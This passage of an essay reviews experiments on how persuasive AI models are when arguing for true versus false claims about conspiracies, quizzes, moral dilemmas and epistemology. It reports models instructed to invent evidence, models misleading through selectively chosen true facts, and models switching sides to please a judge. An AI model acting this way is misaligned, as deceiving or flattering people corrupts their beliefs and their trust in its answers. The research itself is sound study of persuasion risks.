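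Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. They rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100, and only those who gave ratings between 25 and 75 took part. These participants then discussed the theory with an AI model instructed to argue for or against it, and rated their confidence again. In three of the four experiments, the instructions also let the model invent evidence. An AI fact-checker with web access classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so arguing against a theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

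The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief started at about 55. It rose by 13.6 points among people who heard the case for their theory and fell by 12.1 among those who heard the case against. The difference in size could easily be chance, but the data make a truth advantage of more than a point unlikely. Because belief started near the middle of the scale, this is close to an ideal test of whether a lone advocate is more persuasive when arguing for the truth.

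Participants also rated the arguments for conspiracies as stronger than the arguments against them (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5), and said they had learned more from them. They had picked theories they found partly credible, so the model arguing for a theory was partly agreeing with them. Still, grading the two models on these ratings would have rewarded the misleading one, which is a bad sign for the plan to improve AI philosophy by having people grade it.

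Large changes in belief were more common toward the truth than away from it. Belief moved by 40 points or more in 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory, but in only 7% of those who heard the case for it. The case for the theory made up the difference through many small shifts. Perhaps good evidence can settle a question for someone, while a misleading case mostly persuades people that the theory might be true. But the scale may explain some of the gap, because a person who starts at 55 has to reach 95 to rise by 40 points but only has to drop to 15 to fall by 40.

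An ordinary GPT-4o gave much the same result with 814 new participants, and so did three of the four newer models in the last experiment.

| Model, free to invent evidence | Rise in belief after arguments for the theory | Fall in belief after arguments against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without its usual safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
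| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

The exception was GPT-5.2, which usually argued against the conspiracy even when instructed to argue for it. Belief in the conspiracy then fell by 14.0 points. Such a model protects its users only from falsehoods it can detect.

The false beliefs were easy to reverse. After the conversation, the researchers told people who had heard the case for a conspiracy that the AI had probably misled them, and a second AI rebutted its false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief dropped by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before the conversation. With the ordinary model, it dropped by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below. This is encouraging, though the correction came last and was accompanied by an admission of deceit. It also required knowing which claims were false, so nobody could write such a correction for a debate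 between presentists and eternalists.

In the last experiment, people also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After arguments against the theory, the share of people willing to post in its favor fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2. Arguments for the theory had far less effect. Even with Claude Opus 4.6, which raised belief by 23.2 points, the share willing to post in favor rose by only 8.8 points, which could have been chance. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are careful about sharing things that may turn out to be false, because that can damage their reputation. This caution would help the truth less in philosophy, where defending a false view, such as a mistaken theory of time, does little damage to a person's reputation.

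### When the listener already knows something

Quiz questions allow a cleaner comparison, because each has one right answer. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct answers to ten two-option questions. Some took the quiz alone, while others chatted about each question with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for succeeding. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

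People gave the answer Claude argued for 88.6% of the time when that answer was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. This gap overstates the advantage of arguing for the truth, because people who took the quiz alone already got 70.2% right. Compared with them, Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for wrong ones, so arguing for wrong answers had a slightly larger effect.

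Yet there was less room to move up. People working alone got 29.8% of the answers wrong, so a truthful Claude removed about 41% of the errors it could have removed:

12.2 / 29.8 ≈ 0.41

A deceptive Claude removed only about 22% of the correct answers:

15.1 / 70.2 ≈ 0.22

So the same experiment can show a large advantage for truth, a small disadvantage or something in between, depending on the measure. A follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, showed the same pattern, with a gain of 8.3 points and a loss of 17.5. Choosing between these measures requires knowing how often people were right to begin with, which nobody knows for most philosophical questions.

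In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) looked at conversations in which the AI disagreed with a person's first answer to a question about science, logic, probability or general knowledge. Across four experiments, the AI talked people out of a wrong answer 81% of the time and out of a right one 71% of the time.

Nearly all of this advantage came from confident people. The estimated gap was about 1 point among people who were 50% confident in their first answer and about 17 points among those who were 90% confident. Confident people were hard to persuade when their first answer was right, but when it was wrong they changed their minds almost as easily as unsure people did. Presumably those who were right knew something that made the AI's argument less convincing. A philosopher who is sure that the past is unreal may also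 have such knowledge, or may be confident without it.

Some falsehoods were also hard to defend. One question was about when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its day-10 size. The answer is day 9, and when GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it gave in to the other person in 54% of the conversations. People who believe truth has an advantage in argument hope that every false theory has a flaw like this, but the AI never gave in on 11 of the 30 questions.

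In the final experiment, human persuaders showed a bigger truth advantage than the AI did. People succeeded 65% of the time with the truth and 33% with a falsehood, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. The human gap was largest when persuaders argued against the answer they had first given (74% for truths and 26% for falsehoods). When they argued for their own answer, the rates were 56% and 43%, a difference that could be due to chance. So, as with the AI debaters that often conceded, the truth's advantage probably came partly from the difficulty of arguing for something one doesn't believe.

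It is hard to tell whether truth itself makes an AI more persuasive, because the true answer was also the one the model would have given if asked. Jones and colleagues point out that the model may just be more persuasive when it argues for what it is already inclined to say. If so, truth would lose its advantage on any question the model gets wrong.

The researchers also tested whether people learn to distrust an adviser that keeps misleading them. Each person had four conversations with an AI and then a fifth about a question they were unsure of. When people saw the correct answer after every conversation, an AI that had argued for four wrong answers in a row succeeded 61% of the time in the fifth, compared with 95% for one that had argued for four right ones. When they never saw the correct answers, the figures were 89% and 90%. People who take philosophical advice from an AI never see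 the correct answers either.

### Ruling out false claims

Costello and colleagues also told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, in conversations with 818 people. Its arguments for conspiracies then raised belief by only 4.6 points, while its arguments against them still lowered it by 11.0. The truth had no advantage when the model could lie for either side. Among the claims that supported a conspiracy, the share of false ones fell to 6%, from 23% when the same model was free to invent things.

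Part of this advantage arose because the model didn't argue for the conspiracy in about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. Often it began to set out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the researchers compared only conversations in which the model argued for the conspiracy, or would have if told to, the advantage for truth shrank from about 6 points to 3.1, which was barely significant.

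The model could still mislead people with true statements by picking suggestive facts and leaving out the context, which psychologists call paltering. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that paltering did nearly twice as much harm to users after a model had been trained on human feedback. In the conspiracy experiments, when the ordinary model was free to lie, even the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 11.5 points, about the same as the average conversation. So false claims may not account for most of the persuasion, and the instruction may have worked partly by making the model more careful about what it concluded.

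A much larger study of political persuasion suggests the same. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 people in the UK talk with AI models about 707 political issues, and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Of the eight strategies they tried, telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. But it also made the models less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under the others.

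Lying doesn't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. They think the falsehoods were probably a by-product of producing so many claims. The study can't show whether truth has an advantage, because political opinions can't be checked against known answers and a model can use false claims to support a good policy. It does suggest that making a model more persuasive won't necessarily make it more truthful.

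If an AI persuades mainly by presenting facts, it should be much less persuasive on questions that facts can't settle. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested people who already believed a conspiracy theory. A conversation with an AI lowered their belief by 10.9 points. Presenting the conversation as a debate, or warning people that the AI would try to change their minds, made no clear difference. But when the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument, the effect fell to 3.8 points. This instruction removed facts and reasoning together, so it remains unclear how persuasive the AI would be with plenty of reasoning but few facts, as in many philosophical arguments.

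### The same facts in a sound argument and an unsound one

Instructing an AI to be accurate rules out less in philosophical arguments. Even in the conspiracy conversations, the AI made about 35 claims on average, and only about 12 were specific enough about the world for the fact-checker's score to count. The rest included inferences and value judgments. The checkable share would usually be smaller still in an argument about ethics or time.

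Take two accurate statements: most citizens of ancient Athens accepted slavery, and most people in Athens today reject it. A sound argument can start from them:

1. If wide agreement in a society guaranteed that a moral view was true, slavery would be both permissible and wrong.
2. It can't be both.
3. So wide agreement doesn't guarantee that a moral view is true.

An unsound argument can start from them too:

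1. Ancient and modern Athenians disagree about slavery.
2. So there is no truth about whether slavery is wrong.

This conclusion doesn't follow. People once disagreed about whether the Earth moves, and there was a truth about that all along. The argument would be a bad one even if error theorists turned out to be right that there are no moral truths. (Someone who thinks moral claims are true only relative to a society would reject the sound argument as well, on the grounds that the two groups of Athenians don't really contradict each other.)

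Both arguments would pass a fact-check. GPT-4o was also told to be logically accurate, which might have prevented the unsound one. Listeners also sometimes notice bad logic without help. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed people news headlines and explanations of why each was true or false, written by the early model GPT-3. The deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than the honest ones did, but people believed false headlines less when the explanation didn't logically support them.

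An advocate can make the argument valid, though, by adding the premise that if there were a truth about slavery, every society would have agreed on it long ago. The mistake is then in that premise, which no fact-checker can look up. An advocate can repair any invalid argument this way, by adding the claim that if the stated facts are true, so is the conclusion.

To catch this, the model would have to reject false philosophical premises as well as false facts, and it could do so only by relying on its own philosophical opinions. If those opinions are right, the instruction should help the true side, as it did with conspiracy theories. If they are wrong, the model would reject true premises, and the true side would be harder to argue for than without the instruction.

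## Whether moral arguments favor one side or whichever side is argued

Nobody has a list of correct answers to moral questions, but researchers can still look for signs that true moral views are easier to argue persuasively. They can have the same AI argue for a view with some people and against it with others, then compare how much the two groups change their minds.

If arguments for the view raise people's confidence in it as much as arguments against it lower their confidence, a lone advocate of the truth has no advantage on this question, whichever side is right. If the effects differ, the side with the larger effect has an advantage, but it may be the false side. So comparing the two effects can provide evidence against a truth advantage but can't establish one.

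Averages over many questions are weaker evidence. Suppose two moral theories disagree about ten cases and each is right about five. An advocate who moves people 30 points when arguing for the right answer and 10 when arguing for the wrong one will average 20 points for either theory, even though the effect was three times as large for the right answer in every case.

### Two chatbots with opposite principles

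Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots from GPT-4o, one that reasoned from moral rules and a utilitarian one that judged acts by how much well-being they produce overall. 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots, chosen at random, and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 again without a chatbot.

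In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act would do more good than bad, so a utilitarian would accept it and a strict rule follower would not. Someone who rejects the act might care a lot about rules or very little about consequences. The other ten dilemmas help distinguish these motives. In them, a similar harm would do too little good to be worth it, so the utilitarian and the rule follower would both reject it.

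The researchers used a standard method that treats each judgment as having two possible sources. With probability U, a person goes by the consequences. Otherwise, she rejects the harm on principle with probability D. This gives:

Chance of rejecting a harm that does too little good = U + (1 − U) × D

Chance of rejecting a harm that does more good than bad = (1 − U) × D

U is the rate at which someone rejects poorly justified harms minus the rate at which she rejects beneficial ones. If she rejects nine of the ten poorly justified harms and six of the ten beneficial ones, U is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and D is 0.6 / (1 − 0.3), or about 0.86. If a talk with the utilitarian chatbot then leads her to reject only three of the beneficial harms, U doubles to 0.6, while D falls only to 0.75.

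Each chatbot moved people toward the side it argued for. The scores below are scaled so that the average across all participants and all three sessions is about zero.

| | Before | Right after the talk | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based inclination, people who talked to the rule-based chatbot | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Utilitarian inclination, people who talked to the utilitarian chatbot | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

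Right after the talks, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in rule-based inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination, both large by the usual conventions in psychology. Two weeks later they still differed by 0.53 and 0.73.

The immediate gains were 0.83 for the rule-based chatbot and 0.84 for the utilitarian one. With only about 60 people per chatbot, such a close tie is partly luck. A rough calculation from the published statistics gives a margin of error of about 0.34 either way, so one chatbot could have been a good deal more persuasive than the other. But in a second experiment, with 274 Americans, the two effects were again nearly equal. Compared with people who judged the dilemmas without a chatbot, those who talked to the rule-based one scored 0.63 higher on rule-based inclination, and those who talked to the utilitarian one scored 0.61 higher on utilitarian inclination.

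Measuring the two inclinations separately makes the tie harder to interpret, because a person can care a great deal about both rules and consequences. In the first experiment, neither chatbot clearly weakened the inclination it was not promoting, so people may have added a new consideration without giving up an old one. The two scores are also on separate scales, and equal gains don't necessarily mean that equal numbers of verdicts changed. A more direct test would count the changed verdicts in the ten dilemmas where the theories conflict.

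The second experiment did find two differences between the chatbots. The rule-based one lowered people's utilitarian inclination by 0.60, while the utilitarian one had no clear effect on their rule-based inclination. People also rated eleven proposed policies that the chatbots had not mentioned. The analysis linked the rise in rule-based inclination to less willingness to vote for each policy, but found no such link for the rise in utilitarian inclination.

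Lyu and colleagues had predicted this pattern because all eleven policies were changes, and people who worry about breaking moral rules tend to feel safer leaving things as they are. The pattern is weak evidence that the rules are correct, since the policies included abortion rights, the death penalty, a ban on private guns and the torture of terrorists, and few people of any moral outlook would say that all of them should be rejected.

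### Strictness and leniency

A smaller experiment seems to show one side doing better. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong rated eight mildly immoral acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). One act was a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. After rating each act, people talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. Four of the eight conversations were meant to change people's ratings. The other four were about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

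The persuading chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. Among the 26 people who had conversations of both kinds and completed the follow-up, the average rating rose by 1.25 points (from 3.19 to 4.44) when the chatbot argued for strictness, and fell by only 0.39 (from 7.49 to 7.10) when it argued for leniency. The high ratings had slightly further to fall than the low ones had to rise, so a lack of room on the scale can't explain the difference.

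Regression to the mean might explain some of it. A person's rating of the same act varies a little each time, so an unusually low first rating will tend to be followed by a higher one, and an unusually high one by a lower one. Because the first rating determined which way the chatbot argued, regression would move ratings in that direction even if people ignored the chatbot. It would also favor strictness, because the average first rating was about 6, which put a rating of 3.2 nearly three points below average and a rating of 7.5 only a point and a half above.

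Teng and colleagues checked for regression to the mean by looking at acts that people had rated equally high or low but had not discussed. Ratings of those acts did not change significantly over the five minutes, and ratings of discussed acts changed significantly more. So regression alone probably doesn't explain the immediate effect. But people who have just spent five minutes discussing cats and dogs can easily repeat their earlier rating, while any conversation about the act, even a neutral one, might make them reconsider it. A chatbot that discussed the act without taking a side would have been a better comparison.

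The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker, at least for leniency. Two weeks later, people also gave lower ratings to undiscussed acts they had first rated high, as regression to the mean predicts. The ratings lowered by the chatbot stayed low over the same period, as the researchers point out, but if the other ratings were falling toward them, some of the remaining drop would have happened without a chatbot.

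The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot can make people either stricter or more lenient. It is poor evidence that strictness is easier to argue for, because people who gave the same first rating all heard arguments for the same side, except those whose first rating was exactly 5.

The chatbot's instructions may explain why it could persuade people in both directions. It was told to bring up considerations such as foreseeable harm and the duties of someone's role to make people stricter, and motives, pressure and whether the damage could be undone to make them more lenient. The manager has a duty to the rest of the staff and may also be under pressure from family. Both considerations are real, so the chatbot could persuade people without saying anything false by choosing which one to emphasize.

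### Advice with and without reasons

Better arguments can make true moral views easier to argue for only if people respond to the arguments. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested this with the footbridge dilemma. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge to block it, which will kill him. Before judging whether pushing him would be right, 1,269 people read advice for or against sacrificing one person to save five. ChatGPT wrote all the advice, but half the readers thought it came from a "moral advisor." Some versions gave reasons, and others gave only the recommendation.

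| Advice | Judged pushing right after advice in favor | Judged pushing right after advice against |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without reasons | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with reasons | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without reasons | 78% | 19% |

Readers found the advice more plausible when it came with reasons, but they were no more likely to follow it. Krügel and colleagues think people facing a dilemma welcome any way out, and afterwards tell themselves the advice made sense.

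This result counts against the hope that better moral arguments win, but ChatGPT wrote the reasons used in this experiment in December 2022, and they were only a few sentences long. Longer and better arguments might have made a difference. The experiment also had no group without advice, so we can't tell which recommendation changed people's judgments more. The advice to push the stranger probably changed more minds, if only because most people start out opposed to pushing him.

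Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, asked 130 people in Japan to judge two dilemmas, then showed them a ChatGPT argument against each judgment. One was the footbridge dilemma, and in the other someone can save the five by switching the trolley to a track where it will kill one person. About 65% approved of the switch, so most people read an argument against sacrificing one person for five. Only 27% approved of pushing the stranger off the footbridge, so most people read an argument in favor of it. Similar shares reversed their judgment, 32% for the switch and 37% for the footbridge. The two dilemmas differ in other ways, so this is only a rough comparison of arguments for and against the sacrifice.

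People who had found a dilemma difficult were more likely to reverse their judgment, as were less confident people in the switch case. Tamura and colleagues also found that older people with lower scores on cognitive tests were more likely to change their minds about the footbridge. On the previous section's quiz questions, confident people who were right were much harder to move than confident people who were wrong, which suggests that knowledge protected people from being persuaded. Researchers can't make that comparison with a moral dilemma because they have no way to separate people who are right from people who are wrong.

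### Why an advantage for sincerity is not one for truth

In 2025, Carro and colleagues tested their point about sincere debaters on 145 questions without an answer key, most of them moral dilemmas. To find out what each of four AI models believed, they asked every question several times in different words, and they kept only questions on which all four gave stable answers. The models then debated one another with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge, and each argued both for and against the answer it believed.

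All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. The researchers take this as support for the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But GPT-5 also compared pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, without knowing which one the model believed, and usually rated the insincere argument clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence.

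These findings seem to contradict each other. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments, as it sometimes does in people. Another possibility is that the arguments didn't decide most of the debates. The judge heard each question debated many times by different models that swapped sides. It picked the same answer in 84.5% of trials when the two sides wrote their statements simultaneously and in 85.9% when they took turns. With a single adviser and no opponent, it did so in 77.7% of trials. The lowest possible figure was 50%, since there were only two answers. The researchers conclude that the judge's prior beliefs probably mattered a lot.

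Many of the questions were also easy. One asks whether a judge should take a large bribe to let a guilty defendant go. All the debaters thought not, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which judged the debates, very likely agreed before reading the arguments. A model assigned to defend the bribe could write the better argument and still lose. Sincere debaters may have won largely because they were defending what Haiku already believed.

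Even if sincerity itself is persuasive, it helps the truth only when the sincere belief is true. Suppose the side that the models believe wins a share s of debates, whether or not they are right, and that they are right about a share p of the questions. The true side then wins:

W = s × p + (1 − s) × (1 − p)

If s is 0.7 and the models are right 80% of the time, W is 0.62. If they are right half the time, W is 0.5 and the true side has no advantage. If they are right only 30% of the time, W is 0.42, because sincere arguments now favor the false side more often than the true one. Nobody knows how often models are right about contested moral questions. Models trained on similar text may also share mistakes, in which case an AI judge will find a sincere argument for a mistaken position especially convincing.

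Even an AI that chooses its own side may be insincere. When the researchers described a judge whose outlook conflicted with a model's belief, the model often chose to defend the answer the judge would like. When they gave no description, it rarely departed from its own view. People give a chatbot similar information when they describe themselves before asking it a moral question.

### Ninety arguments for giving money away

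Experiments on charity have tested which features of a moral argument move people. In *Engaging Charitable Giving* (2022), Schwitzgebel, McVey and May compared philosophical arguments for donating with a story about a child whose life had been improved by donations. People who read the story gave about $1 more of a possible $10 bonus than people who read an unrelated text. Some of the philosophical arguments worked as well as the story, but others did not.

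Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, and three colleagues then collected 90 arguments, mostly from professional philosophers, psychologists and behavioral economists. *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving* reports two experiments using them. In the first, 2,161 people read either an unrelated text or one of five promising arguments, and the arguments again raised donations by about $1. In the second, 8,982 people each read one of the 90. Arguments did better if they mentioned children, described the specific effects of a donation or emphasized how much good a little money can do. Answering objections and appealing to experts, religion or the reader's own interests were weaker predictors of giving.

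Schwitzgebel gave early figures on his blog, The Splintered Mind. Readers donated an average of $3.76 after arguments that mentioned children, compared with $3.26 after other arguments. They donated $3.29 after arguments that answered objections, compared with $3.45 after those that didn't, and $3.22 after appeals to self-interest, compared with $3.49 after other arguments. The difference for answering objections was barely significant, even before correcting for testing twenty features at once.

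Schwitzgebel warned that the features tended to occur together, which makes it hard to tell which ones made the arguments more effective. For example, appeals to equality had the largest advantage in the results on the blog, but only four arguments included them, and in the fuller analysis, mentioning the equal standing of persons was among the less effective features.

The most successful of the 90 arguments raised $4.88. It uses a thought experiment about a child drowning in a shallow pond, gives an evolutionary explanation of why distant children move people less, and ends with the claim that $5 can save a life by paying for a mosquito net. A net might save a life, but most don't, and the argument omits the odds. A careful philosopher would have included them, which might have reduced donations.

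Philosophers consider answering objections a large part of arguing well, and Mill thought it was most of the case for any disputed moral opinion. Answering objections may not have helped here because it introduced readers to objections they would not have thought of themselves. In a debate the opponent raises the objections anyway, so an advocate who can answer them should do better than these figures suggest.

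All 90 arguments were for giving, so the experiments can't show that giving is easier to argue for than keeping the money. Someone arguing for keeping it could also mention children, such as the reader's own, and say exactly what $10 would buy them.

### Order effects among philosophers

Trained philosophers can be swayed by features that have nothing to do with the quality of an argument, such as the order in which they read moral cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that this order affected philosophers' judgments about as much as it affected other people's.

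Schwitzgebel and Cushman then looked for philosophers who were immune to order effects. For *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Some of them rated two trolley cases, one where someone flips a switch and one where someone pushes a hiker in front of the runaway car. When the switch case came first, 24% rated the two acts as equally good or bad, compared with 45% when the push case came first. The order of the cases therefore affected how participants answered a question that philosophers have argued about for decades, whether the two acts are morally equivalent.

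The order affected philosophers no less than other academics. Nor was the effect smaller among those who were familiar with the trolley problem, claimed expertise on it, or said they had held a stable opinion about it before the experiment. Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of the case. They took about twice as long as the rest, but the order affected them just as much. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post on Daily Nous, a website for philosophers, reports that later studies confirmed that moral philosophers are subject to order effects.

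Defenders of Rawls's method count on people to compensate for order effects, but this experiment suggests that knowing the cases well and stopping to think are not enough. An AI advocate could gain a considerable advantage by choosing which case a philosopher considered first, without making any bad arguments.

Philosophers' general principles may be more stable than their verdicts on cases. In the 2012 experiment, the order of the cases also changed which principles philosophers accepted afterwards, but the later experiment did not replicate this. The later experiment asked about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means of helping others than to harm them as a side effect. Of the philosophers who read the switch case first, 59% accepted the doctrine, compared with 62% of those who read the cases in the other order, a difference that could easily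 be due to chance.

### Whether the truth would win later

Someone who believes that truth has an advantage in ethics can accept nearly all of this. Only the AI judge in the sincerity experiment saw an opponent's rebuttal, and most people gave their verdict within minutes. Perhaps argument helps the true and false sides equally at first, but helps the true side more once people have heard the objections or had time to think.

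Rebuttal matters because a lone advocate of a false view won't mention its flaws. For example, belief in conspiracy theories rose easily but fell again when a second AI corrected the false claims. But that AI could point to false statements of fact. Someone rebutting the utilitarian chatbot would have to argue that some harms are wrong even when they do more good than bad, and people who had just accepted the opposite might not agree. Someone rebutting the rule-based chatbot would have the same problem in reverse.

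The evidence that reflection favors one side is weaker. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, people kept about 72% of the shift toward rules after two weeks and about 81% of the shift toward utilitarianism. The researchers describe only the shift toward rules as fading, because only that decline was statistically significant. But the declines were 0.23 and 0.16, which are too close to show that one view lasts better than the other. Two weeks is also a short time, and nobody had asked the participants to think about the dilemmas during it.

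Schwitzgebel and Cushman were surprised by their results. They still doubted that the order of the cases would change the mind of someone like Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the best-known work on the trolley problem. They are probably right about her, but a settled opinion can still be wrong, and philosophers hold equally settled opinions on both sides of most moral disputes.

A better test would start with people the two chatbots had persuaded in opposite directions. Each group would then hear the other chatbot's case, followed by several rounds of rebuttals over a few months. If both groups reached the same verdicts, the reason might be that those verdicts are true, but it could also be a bias everyone shares. If they still disagreed, and moral questions have one right answer for everyone, then at least one group would still be wrong after hearing the other side's best arguments.

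## Whether people follow the better argument in metaphysics and epistemology

Researchers have a clearer standard for judging answers in epistemology, the study of knowledge and of what people have good reason to believe, than in ethics. Textbooks treat a particular verdict on one famous kind of case as settled, so researchers can study whether arguments lead people toward that verdict or away from it.

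### The stopped clock

John looks at the town hall clock in bright daylight to find out the time. It shows 11, so he believes that it is 11 am. He is right, but the clock stopped exactly 24 hours ago, and if he had looked five minutes later he would have been wrong.

On a traditional account, to know something is to have a justified true belief. If John believes it is 11 because a stopped public clock happens to show the right time, his belief is true, and it is justified because reading a public clock is a good way to tell the time. The account therefore implies that he knows it is 11. Epistemologists usually say that he doesn't, because he was right by luck. Bertrand Russell described a stopped clock in 1948, but philosophers call such examples Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who used others in 1963 to attack the traditional account.

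The example of John's clock, like that of the ten people in torment who are joined by ten more, is meant to refute a theory by showing that it has a false consequence. It takes a minute to explain and no training to follow, but it can persuade only a judge who agrees that John doesn't know the time.

The philosopher Tomasz Wysocki tested whether arguments affect that judgment. He gave people in the United States, India, Poland and Spain a version of the clock case, sometimes followed by a short argument that John knows the time or that he doesn't. Neither argument made a significant difference. If people ignored philosophical arguments in general, having better arguments wouldn't help the true side persuade them.

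Wysocki's argument that John knows the time was poor, however. It relied on his belief being true and on the possibility that it might be useful to him, since he may have a train to catch, but a lucky guess can be both true and useful. In work published in 2023, other researchers repeated the experiment in English with 740 people and added a better argument, that John has strong evidence because he can see the clock clearly and town hall clocks are usually reliable.

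| What people read after the case | Share who said John "really knows" the time |
|---|---|
| An argument that he was right by luck | 11.4% |
| No argument | 16.8% |
| The poor argument that he knows | 18.4% |
| The better argument that he knows | 25.4% |

The poor argument had no significant effect, while the better one raised the share by almost 9 points. This is only weak evidence that people noticed the difference in quality, because testing that requires comparing the two arguments for knowledge with each other. Of the 185 people who read each, 34 agreed with the poor argument and 47 with the better one. By a rough calculation, a gap that large would turn up about one time in ten even if the arguments were equally persuasive.

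Suppose people did notice. If the textbooks are right about John, the better argument had a false conclusion, and its quality led more people into error.

### Jill's opinion

The researchers then ran a larger experiment with 1,665 people, using a slightly corrected clock case and two others. In one, a waiter works in an area where most dollar notes are fake, though nobody knows it. His manager pays him with a ten-dollar note that happens to be genuine. Does he know that she has given him ten dollars? In the other, Paul's wife is late home from work, and a hospital tells him it has admitted a woman with her name. He rushes out, believing his wife is in hospital. She is, but in a different hospital, and the woman he heard about is a stranger.

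Participants read each case as a conversation between two friends. Tom describes the case and asks Jill what she thinks. Sometimes Jill replies that she is in a hurry and will tell him over lunch. Sometimes she argues that the person in the case has knowledge, because a true belief that rests on strong evidence is enough. Sometimes she argues that the person was right only by luck, and that nobody can know something that way.

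When Jill put off her answer until lunch, 53.7% of participants said that the person had knowledge. After she argued for knowledge the figure was 65.8%, and after she argued against it, 44.0%. The shifts were therefore:

Argument for knowledge: 65.8 − 53.7 = 12.1 points

Argument against knowledge: 53.7 − 44.0 = 9.7 points

If the textbook verdict is right in all three cases, Jill was defending a falsehood when she argued for knowledge, and she moved people 2.4 points further than when she defended the truth. The margin of error on that gap is about ten points either way, so the result is compatible with a modest advantage for either truth or falsehood.

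The researchers chose arguments that seem good at first sight, and they think it is reasonable to be moved by such arguments even though some turn out to be mistaken. That is fair, because nobody could do philosophy if they had to wait for a debate to end before giving its arguments any weight. But Jill's argument for knowledge assumes that a true belief based on strong evidence is always knowledge, which is the claim Gettier cases are meant to disprove. This is a serious weakness, and an opponent could have pointed it out. Jill had no opponent, so the experiment resembles consultancy, and the false side may have done as well as it did because nobody mentioned the flaw.

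The waiter case is harder to score because the correct answer is disputed. The textbook answer is that he doesn't know he has ten dollars, but 81% of participants who heard no argument said that he does. In earlier research, most expert epistemologists also leaned that way about a similar case. The luck argument clearly changed people's minds only in the waiter case, where its conclusion is most in doubt. In the clock and hospital cases, the drop after that argument could have been chance. Whether the argument corrected a common mistake or spread one depends on whether the textbooks or the surveyed experts are right.

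Even on the stopped clock case, people were more divided than its reputation would suggest. In the second experiment, 45% of those who heard no argument said that John knows the time. Only 17% said so in Wysocki's version, probably because it asked whether John "really knows" or "only believes," which makes knowing sound like a stronger claim. That 28-point difference is larger than the average difference of 22 points between Jill's two arguments, so the wording of the question may have mattered more than which side Jill argued for.

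It is also uncertain how much Jill's reasons contributed. She always gave reasons with her opinion, so some people might have agreed with her without them. Readers of the footbridge dilemma followed ChatGPT's advice about equally often whether or not it came with reasons. But the poor argument in the smaller experiment also supported a verdict and hardly moved anyone, which is some evidence that people weren't simply agreeing with Jill. The researchers also consider whether Jill merely drew attention to a feature of the case, such as the luck. They reply that pointing out a relevant feature is part of giving a reason, which seems right.

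### What philosophers think of arguments about God

Few of the people who read about John's clock had probably thought about such cases before, whereas philosophers who assess an argument for the existence of God have usually had an opinion on the question for years.

Tobia's *Does Religious Belief Impact Philosophical Analysis?* describes a survey in which Helen De Cruz asked philosophers of religion and theologians to rate arguments for and against the existence of God, from very weak to very strong. Theists rated the arguments for God higher than atheists did, and the arguments against God lower.

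One explanation is that belief distorts judgment. Theists may rate the arguments for God too highly because they want them to succeed or find their premises familiar, and atheists may do the same with the arguments on their side. If so, a judge with a settled opinion will mostly reward whichever advocate shares it, as Claude 3.5 Haiku may have done when it judged debates about moral dilemmas.

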